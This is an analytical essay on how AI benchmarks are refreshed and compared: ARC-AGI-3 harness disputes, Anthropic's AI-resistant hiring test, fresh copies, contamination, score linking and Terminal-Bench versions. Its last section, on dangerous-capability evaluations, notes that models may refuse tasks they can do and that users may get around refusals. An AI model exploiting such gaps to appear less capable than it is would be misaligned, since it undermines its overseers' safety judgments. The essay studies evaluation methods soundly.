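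ARC Prize had a good reason for its strict harness, because when a harness is designed for the test, part of the score reflects the designers' skill. A team at Duke University had written a harness for a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an unverified 36% on the public games with the same model and a harness in which one agent directs several others.

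Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a spring 2026 interview with Push to Talk, *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, that the foundation accepts anything a developer builds into a publicly available model, but not extra instructions written for the games. That rule seems to allow the memory features OpenAI offers every customer, and The Decoder reports that Chollet agreed, as long as testers state the settings and the cost.

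ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gave both scores in September. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, compared with 62.7% at the highest setting on the standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

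The standard harness score is useful because every developer's model is tested under the same conditions, including the need to take good notes. The adapter is fairer for comparing AI with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. A person who had to play from written notes alone would probably do much worse. Even Astra's 62.7% is probably better than an average tester's score, given how few people completed whole games.

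The dispute also casts doubt on earlier explanations of why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%, and concluded that they often noticed what an action did but failed to work out the rules of the game. In one example, a painting game, Opus 4.7 learned to rotate a container and pour paint but never combined the two. OpenAI later showed GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of that game with the memory features on, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. Sol is a different model from Opus 4.7, but losing its reasoning after every move could make any model appear unable to work out the rules.

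### The residual gap

The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". When AI masters one kind of task, the foundation looks for others that people still do better. The report also argues that the older versions became vulnerable to preparation, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the results.

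This is much like coaching from past papers, and there is some evidence that it happened. Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering of colours in its reasoning, even though the test instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model had therefore learned from ARC material, but much of that material is public and meant for training, and this one detail doesn't show how much the score was inflated. Faisal reports a more suggestive result from the 2026 contest: a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. A model that small is unlikely to have much general ability, so narrow preparation can probably earn at least a third of the marks.

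Preparation is a good reason to replace the tasks, but the versions don't all measure the same thing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", the ability to work out a rule from given examples. ARC-AGI-3 also requires the test-taker to explore, choose goals and plan. Faisal says the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test the ability to create new ideas. Plotting a model's scores on all these versions as one line would therefore combine measurements of different abilities.

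A series of scores on the hardest remaining tasks also can't show how much progress AI has made. Suppose a pupil can't do any of the twenty topics on an arithmetic syllabus, and her teacher always tests her on one she hasn't mastered. If she learns a topic every month, her scores will stay near zero for twenty months, until the teacher has nothing left to test. The teacher can measure her progress by counting the topics that remain, but ARC Prize has no such list for human abilities.

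Choosing tasks that people can do and AI can't also exaggerates the difference between them. If a person and a model each solve 500 of the same 1,000 puzzles and their mistakes are unrelated, the person solves about 250 that the model doesn't. On a test made of those puzzles, the person scores 100% and the model 0%.

The selection does no harm if the claim is only that AI can't yet do everything people can. One sound task that most people can learn and no AI can is enough to show that, however the testers found it. Kamradt calls this a falsifiable claim. ARC Prize said in 2025 that when it can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, AGI will have arrived.

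In practice, it is hard to say what would falsify it. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, told Push to Talk that an unsolved ARC-AGI-3 would be strong evidence against AGI, but a solved one wouldn't prove it had arrived. That is logically sound, but it means a high score on any version only leads to a search for the next one. The search has no stated limit, and a determined team can probably find an odd weakness in any system. ARC-AGI-4 may also conflict with the foundation's own definition, because many people might struggle to invent something new in a short test session.

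The foundation could make the claim easier to test by fixing the size of the search in advance. Designers could make 100 new games without seeing any model play, keep those that most testers complete, and report how many a leading model fails. If one year's model fails 60% of them and the next year's fails 5%, the gap has narrowed. Repeated searches that find nothing AI fails would count against the claim that an important gap remains.

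### Forecasts from the first scores

Some of the makers' more specific predictions have already failed. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even after it could complete the games. Astra, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation acknowledged this in September and now says that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it understands how a game works.

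Donkers was confident the test would last. Speaking for himself, he told Push to Talk that only a system built on "a completely new paradigm" would master it, and that a large AI company wouldn't do so just by spending more money and using more computing power. A large AI company's model scored 99.9% little more than five months after the launch. The forum post's writer similarly hadn't expected scores on ARC-AGI-2 as high as Gemini's 85%.

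Such forecasts go wrong partly because a score near zero is a poor measure of how much a model still has to improve. Chollet and colleagues had warned that scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 were mostly noise. The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 makes early progress even harder to see, because a model can't try a level until it has completed the ones before, later levels carry more weight, and slow play lowers the score so much.

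Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing each level it reaches in a five-level game. If it takes twice as many actions as people, its expected score is about 1%. If it takes the same number, its expected score is 4%, which rises to 19% if its chance per level is 60%, and to 69% if its chance is 90%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a long failure followed by a sudden breakthrough. The 0.5% in March was evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't complete most of the games under the standard conditions, but it was little evidence of how long that would last.

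### Anthropic's hiring test

Anthropic's test was for human job applicants, who could use AI. The company hires performance engineers to make programs run faster on the specialised chips it uses for AI. In early 2024 it began giving applicants four hours to speed up a slow program that ran on a simulated chip. The score was the number of clock cycles the finished program needed, and fewer was better. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, described its history in January 2026.

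Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that about 1,000 applicants took the hiring test over a year and a half, and that it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineers. By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit. The test could still identify the very best applicants, but a good score from anyone else might only show that they had let Claude do the work.

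Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started the second version there. He also gave the simulated chip new features, removed a part that Claude had already solved, and cut the time to two hours. This version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, but stopped because it thought the chip's memory limited further gains. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit and matched the best two-hour human result, which came from an applicant who had used Claude 4 heavily.

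Hume didn't want to ban AI, since engineers use it on the job and a ban would be hard to enforce. Requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone also seemed unfair. Applicants typically spent half the time understanding the problem, so they would always be catching up with what Claude had done.

Hume first tried another realistic problem, based on a difficult piece of his own work at Anthropic. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to block the shortcut, but Claude solved the new version too when he let it think for longer. Hume thinks the problem was too familiar, because engineers have dealt with it on many kinds of chip and Claude could draw on what they had learned.

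For the third version, Hume gave up on realism and switched to puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, in which applicants must write the shortest possible program using a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried on it. He wrote more and had colleagues check that people less familiar with the puzzles could still beat Claude. He wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have," and he regrets losing the realism and variety of the original test.

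The change resembles a switch in task format combined with an adversarial refresh, with Claude as the adversary model. But Anthropic isn't trying to rank Claude, so the puzzles aren't unfair to any test taker just because Claude failed them. It also makes sense for the company to test what people can add to Claude's work, but the puzzles only do this if people beat Claude at them for the same reasons that they are useful in the job. Hume says that his engineers now spend much of their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, and checking and simplifying Claude's code, which are hard to test in a short time. Claude struggled with the puzzles because they were unusual, and an engineer could be excellent at checking Claude's code but only average at writing programs under strange restrictions.

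Hume reports that early scores "correlate well with the caliber of candidates' past work", and that one of his most capable colleagues has beaten every applicant so far. This is encouraging, but he doesn't say how many applicants the correlation covers, how strong it is, or whether the people who judged the past work already knew the scores. One colleague's result is also weak evidence, especially if Hume chose someone he expected to do well.

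The correlation is also least informative about applicants with little past work to judge, and the test matters most for them because Anthropic has little else to go on. Several of its best engineers came straight from university, and their results on the original test made the company confident enough to hire them. To find out whether the puzzles can also identify such applicants, Anthropic would need to compare scores with later job performance. It could get an earlier indication by giving the puzzles to engineers who had taken the original test and checking whether the best ones still scored highest.

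Claude's performance on the original test also depended on its harness. Opus 4.5 reached 1,790 cycles in an ordinary session, 1,579 after two hours in a harness that let it use more computing power, and 1,363 after many hours in an improved harness. Hume said the best human result with unlimited time was still substantially better than Claude's, and published the original test as an open challenge. He tried the new puzzles on Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

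## Checks across AI benchmarks by fresh copies, correlations and common scales

AI models, unlike job applicants, can easily take both the old and the new version of a test, so researchers can check in several ways whether the two measure the same thing. They can write a fresh copy of a benchmark and see whether models score as well on it. They can also check whether a revised test still ranks models in the same order as other tests of the same ability, or try to put scores from different versions on one scale.

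### Fresh copies of ImageNet and GSM8K

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and paid workers to check the labels, and they did not look at which photographs classifiers got wrong. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking barely changed, and the models with the best original scores tended to drop the least. If years of tuning to the old photographs had inflated scores, the newest models should have dropped the most.

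In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained most of the drop. Recht's team had asked workers whether each photograph showed the object on its label, and had chosen new photographs that workers accepted about as often as the old ones. Only about ten workers saw each photograph, so the measured acceptance rates depended partly on luck. Suppose workers would accept each old photograph 70% of the time, and the pool of new ones has 100 photographs of that quality and 900 that workers would accept only 50% of the time. If the team keeps those that exactly seven of ten workers accept, it will keep about 27 of the better photographs and 105 of the worse ones. The new set then appears to match the old one at 70%, but workers would accept its photographs only 54% of the time on average. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this effect, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained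 unexplained. A new copy of a test can therefore be harder than the original even when nobody has selected items because a model fails them.

For GSM1k (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and the drop tended to be larger for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

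### Copies written by software

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of fresh copies. GPT-5 turned each original problem into a question template, a generator that fills the blanks with valid values, and a program that calculates the answer. The program had to reproduce the known answer to the original problem. Experts then solved the competition-level copies and found no errors.

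Sixteen models answered the originals and the copies five times each. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, and Beyond-AIME is a less widely used set of problems that are at least as hard as AIME's hardest.

| Benchmark | Average on originals | Average on fresh copies | Models that scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 |
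| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 |

The copying process doesn't seem to make problems harder in general, since scores on Beyond-AIME hardly changed. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with particular AIME problems, especially the older ones. In one failure, a model relied on a feature of the original problem's square grid, although the grid in the copy wasn't square.

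The familiarity explanation is probably right for AIME 2024, but the comparison between years is weaker evidence for it. Cheng and colleagues' 95% interval for the 2024 drop, 11 to 17 points, reflects differences between models, all of which faced copies of the same 30 problems. If the drop varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is about 5.5 points for each year, and the seven-point difference between the years could be chance. Two other AI models wrote copies that gave similar results, but they started from the same problems. The 2024 problems may just have relied more on convenient special values.

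Familiarity also affected some models much more than others. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place on AIME 2024 to twelfth on the copies, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. But each copy keeps the original problem's calculation, so the copies can't rule out narrow preparation for AIME's usual types of problem, just as the parallel form in the 1991 school study couldn't rule out narrow preparation for its test.

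The same software can also change the calculation to make a problem harder. This worked on the saturated AIME problems, but on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems filtered to challenge strong models, the average score rose from 32% to 45%. Regression to the mean is one likely cause, because some of the original problems had passed the filter partly through bad luck or quirks that a rewritten problem doesn't share. Cheng and colleagues give two other causes. A program must be able to calculate every answer, which favours problems that a model can solve by trying all the cases, and their automatic checks tend to reject the hardest problems. Plain copies of AMO-Bench, with new values but the same calculations, would measure the effect of the filter more directly.

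Unchanged scores on a fresh copy of a benchmark are reassuring only if the models received the new questions. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) describes a check in which the software changed the layout of questions from two safety benchmarks, but the scoring program rebuilt the prompts from the old version. Every model input was identical to the original, so the check would have reported perfect stability. The study covers only two small models, but an error like this can't be detected from the published scores of any study.

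### Changed tasks, stricter marking and leaked answers

The newest copies test programming. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original programming tasks whose solutions were never added to the public projects they concern, which limits contamination. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper treats these large drops as a sign that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks. However, the comparison has no equivalent of Beyond-AIME, so the changed tasks may also be harder for a model that has never seen the originals.

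Another project, *SWE-ABS* (2026), kept the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and changed only the tests used to mark them. It generated plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes. The top five AI agents lost 14.6 points on average, the leader dropped to fifth, and all of the top 30 changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, as OpenAI found with the old ones, but the old ranking clearly depended on how much faulty code the old tests accepted.

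Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base also gave direct evidence of leaked questions. After answering a test question, it sometimes wrote out the next ones in the test, with their answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that the model reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older programming benchmark, along with their official solutions. It also reproduced 80% of GSM8K. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong on 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of four models.

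The original score may be too high, but the adjusted one is almost certainly too low, because a model gets no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%. Only a fifth of the questions still count, and ERNIE got about 86% of those right. If those questions are as hard as the rest, leaked answers raised its score by only about 5 points, although ERNIE may also have memorised questions that it didn't reproduce word for word. A fresh copy of the test would give a fairer estimate.

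### Tests that should agree with each other

A fresh copy of a benchmark shows whether performance carries over to similar questions, but not whether those questions measure the intended ability. Psychologists check this by comparing different tests. Two arithmetic tests should rank pupils in a similar order (convergent validity), and an arithmetic test should agree less closely with a spelling test (discriminant validity).

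Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 benchmarks. They gave each benchmark a label, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and ran 53 models on it. Four benchmarks hardly separated the models, and another four had problems with answer formats. They compared the models' rankings on the remaining 48.

Tests of the same capability agreed well, but tests of different capabilities often agreed just as well, except for summarisation. For pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, one ability score per model predicted its answers on both almost as well as a separate score for each benchmark did. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, perhaps because a word like "bias" covers several things.

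Capability tests agree partly because the models vary so much in size. The open models had between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Arithmetic and spelling tests would also rank a school's pupils in much the same order if the pupils ranged in age from six to eighteen. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Reasoning and knowledge may therefore be easier to tell apart among the leading models, which refreshed benchmarks usually compare.

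Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared label did. Benchmarks marked by a language model formed a separate group. Testers who replace multiple-choice questions with written answers may therefore change the ranking more than they would by changing the subject.

The BBQ benchmark seemed to be mislabelled as a test of social bias. One question asks which of two people, a man and a woman, is strong, when the passage says only that both go to the gym. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might name the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

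Testers could check a refreshed benchmark in the same way, but a high correlation can hide serious unfairness to one model. Suppose 20 models take both versions, and the only change in ranking is that the adversary model falls from first to eleventh while ten others move up one place. The rank correlation is still 0.92, so a reader who saw only that number might conclude that the two versions measure almost the same thing, even though the original leader is now in the bottom half. Testers should also report which models moved and whether they are related to the adversary.

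### Private questions

Hiding the questions is a common way to protect a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends keeping some items private. It also explains that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers keep the methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark, so over time their methods suit that benchmark better, even if nobody sees the answers.

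Consistent with this explanation, Akhtar and colleagues found that the 8 private benchmarks in their sample were about as saturated as the 52 public ones. They suggest that secrecy doesn't help once the general character of a test is widely known, but they didn't test this. With so few private benchmarks, the comparison could also miss a difference of 30 percentage points in the share that are saturated. And saturated scores aren't necessarily inflated, so the result doesn't show that private questions fail to prevent score inflation.

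Age and size predicted saturation better. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although that trend alone was not statistically significant, and benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also recommend regular updates, including adversarial ones. Such updates will usually lower saturation by their measure, which depends only on how far apart the top scores are. A test that separates two equally good models because its questions were chosen to defeat one of them would appear unsaturated.

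### Linking an old test to a new one

Linking places scores from different versions of a test on one scale. School examiners often do this with shared items, called anchor items. Suppose last year's model got 40 out of 50 on an arithmetic test, and this year's model takes a revised test that keeps 20 of the old items and adds 30 new ones.

| Model | Shared items | New items | Total on its own test |
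|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 80% | Not taken | 80% |
| This year's | 90% | 60% | 72% |

This year's model did better than last year's on the items that both took, even though its total was lower. Testers can also estimate how last year's model would have done on the new items. This year's model has odds of success of 9 to 1 on the shared items and 1.5 to 1 on the new ones, a sixth as high. If the same ratio holds for last year's model, its odds of 4 to 1 on the shared items become 2 to 3 on the new ones, which is a 40% success rate. Its total on the revised test would then be 56%, well below the 72% that this year's model scored.

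As with coached pupils, the estimate will be wrong if this year's model has seen the shared items in its training data. With AI, testers can do without shared items by running the same models on both full versions.

Adversarial selection can also distort the link between two versions of a test. Suppose the testers link the versions through a single model that gets 90% on the old one and 60% on the new one, and the new questions were chosen to defeat that model. Its odds of a correct answer fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six. Another model is equally good on the old version but makes different mistakes, so it gets 75% on the new one, or odds of 3:1. Multiplying by six gives 18:1, which puts its estimated score on the old version at about 95% instead of 90%. Using several models that played no part in choosing the questions would reduce this error.

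### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

Linking two versions is fairly simple, but many AI models have never been tested on the same benchmark. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

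Their formula treats a whole benchmark much as an item response model treats a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The numbers have no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1.

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3, the formula predicts a score of about 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. They could measure this over a long period because new benchmarks replace old ones as they saturate.

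The formula represents a model's capability with a single number. This works fairly well on average, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues also think the scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

Adversarially chosen items more seriously violate the formula's assumption that a benchmark is equally difficult for every model. A benchmark filtered against one model is harder for that model, and often for related models, than for others of equal capability. Allowing for this would require a separate penalty for each affected pair of model and benchmark, and testers usually don't have enough data to tell such a penalty from a real weakness.

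In the linking example, the second model's odds were twice as high as they should have been. On a benchmark with an α of 2, that would add about 0.35 units to its estimated capability, or more than seven months of progress at the usual rate. Results from other benchmarks would normally reduce the error, but it could build up if many new benchmarks exclude whatever the current leading models can do. Those models would then look weaker than they are, and a later model with different mistakes would seem to have improved suddenly.

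Ho and colleagues also use the scale to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress, so false leaps could mislead them. They found that the speed of progress roughly doubled after April 2024. In simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and those simulations didn't include adversarial selection. They recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Testers could make the scale more reliable by leaving out a model's result on any benchmark that the model or a close relative helped to filter.

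### Terminal-Bench's numbered versions

Terminal-Bench tests whether AI agents can complete tasks, such as configuring a network or analysing data, by typing commands into a computer. Its makers have released five versions in 15 months.

| Version | Release | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | May 2025 | 80 | |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks with better checks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
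| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder tasks in seven domains |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, 19 repaired, more time |

Merrill and colleagues (2026) report in *Terminal-Bench* that leading models scored below 65% when version 2.0 appeared. Flaws in the test caused some of the failures. According to the paper, some tasks depended on outside software that had since changed, and others didn't allow enough time or memory. One task's instructions called for one database language, but its tests required another. After the makers fixed these problems, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose 12.1%, the largest gain they reported. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable, and no task remained unsolved.

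Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. It added kinds of work such as computer-aided design, music and formal proofs, so it measures a broader ability as well as being harder. The Terminal-Bench announcement gives the scores of six models on both versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
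| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

None of these models got worse, so the 50-point fall in the top score reflects the new tasks. Results from models tested on both versions can also be used to roughly convert scores from one version to the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% on version 3.0, slightly more than Fable 5, so it would probably have scored about 84% on version 2.1. Grok 4.5 fell from second to fourth, but this may be chance. It had led the next two models by less than a point on version 2.1, and with about 370 attempts each on version 3.0, two equally good models would often differ by three points.

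The makers had frontier agents try each new task during the review, partly to check that it was well defined. They wanted difficult tasks, but they don't describe a rule for keeping a task because a model failed it. There is also no clear sign in the scores that the new version is unfair to one company's models, since models from Anthropic and OpenAI still had similar scores.

A rebuilt test can be much harder to link to the original. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports six models' scores on the old and new versions of a programming benchmark. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. A simple conversion table can't fit both results, because the two models switched order. SWE-2's old score may have been inflated, or the model may be weak at something the new version added, such as security patches. Fresh tasks written to the old specification would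 help distinguish these explanations.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's makers removed two tasks because every model in the latest generation had solved them in all five attempts. Removing them can't change the order of those models, as with the physics problems dropped from CritPt. They removed two more because models refused to do them, two because solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems. They also gave agents eight hours for every task because some models had been running out of time.

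Terminal-Bench's version numbers now have a fixed meaning. The first number goes up when models need to be rerun, the second when only the grading has changed, and the third when old results remain usable. This is a good rule, because readers can tell from the version numbers that they shouldn't compare a score on 3.0 directly with one on 4.0. It should still be possible to link scores on the two versions, since about 47 tasks have the same content in both. But the new time limit may make some of those tasks easier, so the makers would also need to run some of the same models on both versions.

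Familiarity with version 4.0 may already be a problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a task on writing Bach-style harmony, included four vocal ranges that appear only in the hidden tests. Vocal ranges are fairly standard, so it might have guessed them. But an automatic judge found signs of hidden rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi-K3. A score on 4.0 can therefore be too high just months after a refresh.

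### Failure as evidence that AI is safe

Companies also use benchmarks to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies that require stronger precautions once a model reaches certain abilities, such as giving serious help with biological weapons. If a model fails a test of tasks easier than the dangerous one, its score acts as an upper bound on its ability.

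This argument became harder to make in early 2026 because models were passing too many of the tests. METR, which evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, times skilled people on tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% range was 60 hours. The model had completed more than 80% of the tasks and failed too few to locate its limit.

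An obvious response is to add tasks that the model can't do. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that new benchmarks have to find places where models still struggle, such as tasks with images, very long projects or problems that no human has solved. This is sensible for tracking progress, but testers who search for tasks a model fails will find some whether or not the model is dangerous. The same article mentions a grade-school problem that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong, which doesn't show that the model can't do advanced mathematics.

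Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. They give it a fair sample of the tasks that the ability requires. A model with the ability would fail this test 10% of the time, and a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 50% to about 10%. Suppose the testers instead use only tasks that similar models have failed. A model with the ability might fail that test 80% of the time, and a model without it 98% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops only to about 45%.

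A model can also fail for reasons that wouldn't stop someone who wanted to misuse it. A test can make success impossible by mistake, as some Terminal-Bench tasks did before they were repaired. A restrictive harness can lower a model's score, as on ARC-AGI-3, but a determined user can try many other harnesses. A model may refuse a task it can do, but a user might find a way around the refusal. A success is therefore much stronger evidence of an ability than a failure is of its absence.

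A model's failure is more informative when the task is a step nobody could skip. If every route to a weapon requires a particular laboratory technique, and a model can't help a novice with it even after experts have tried hard to get its best performance, that is good evidence that the model can't help a novice complete the whole project. The testers have to choose the step because the project needs it, and keep it in the test whether or not the model passes.

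Other kinds of evidence are slow, expensive or easy to dispute. Researchers can measure whether people do better at a realistic task with AI than without it, but such studies can take months, and companies may release new models in the meantime. Testers can write longer tasks, but having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic resorted partly to asking 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. They probably knew more about the model's weaknesses than any benchmark had revealed, but outsiders have little reason to rely on a company's staff to judge whether its own product has crossed a safety threshold.
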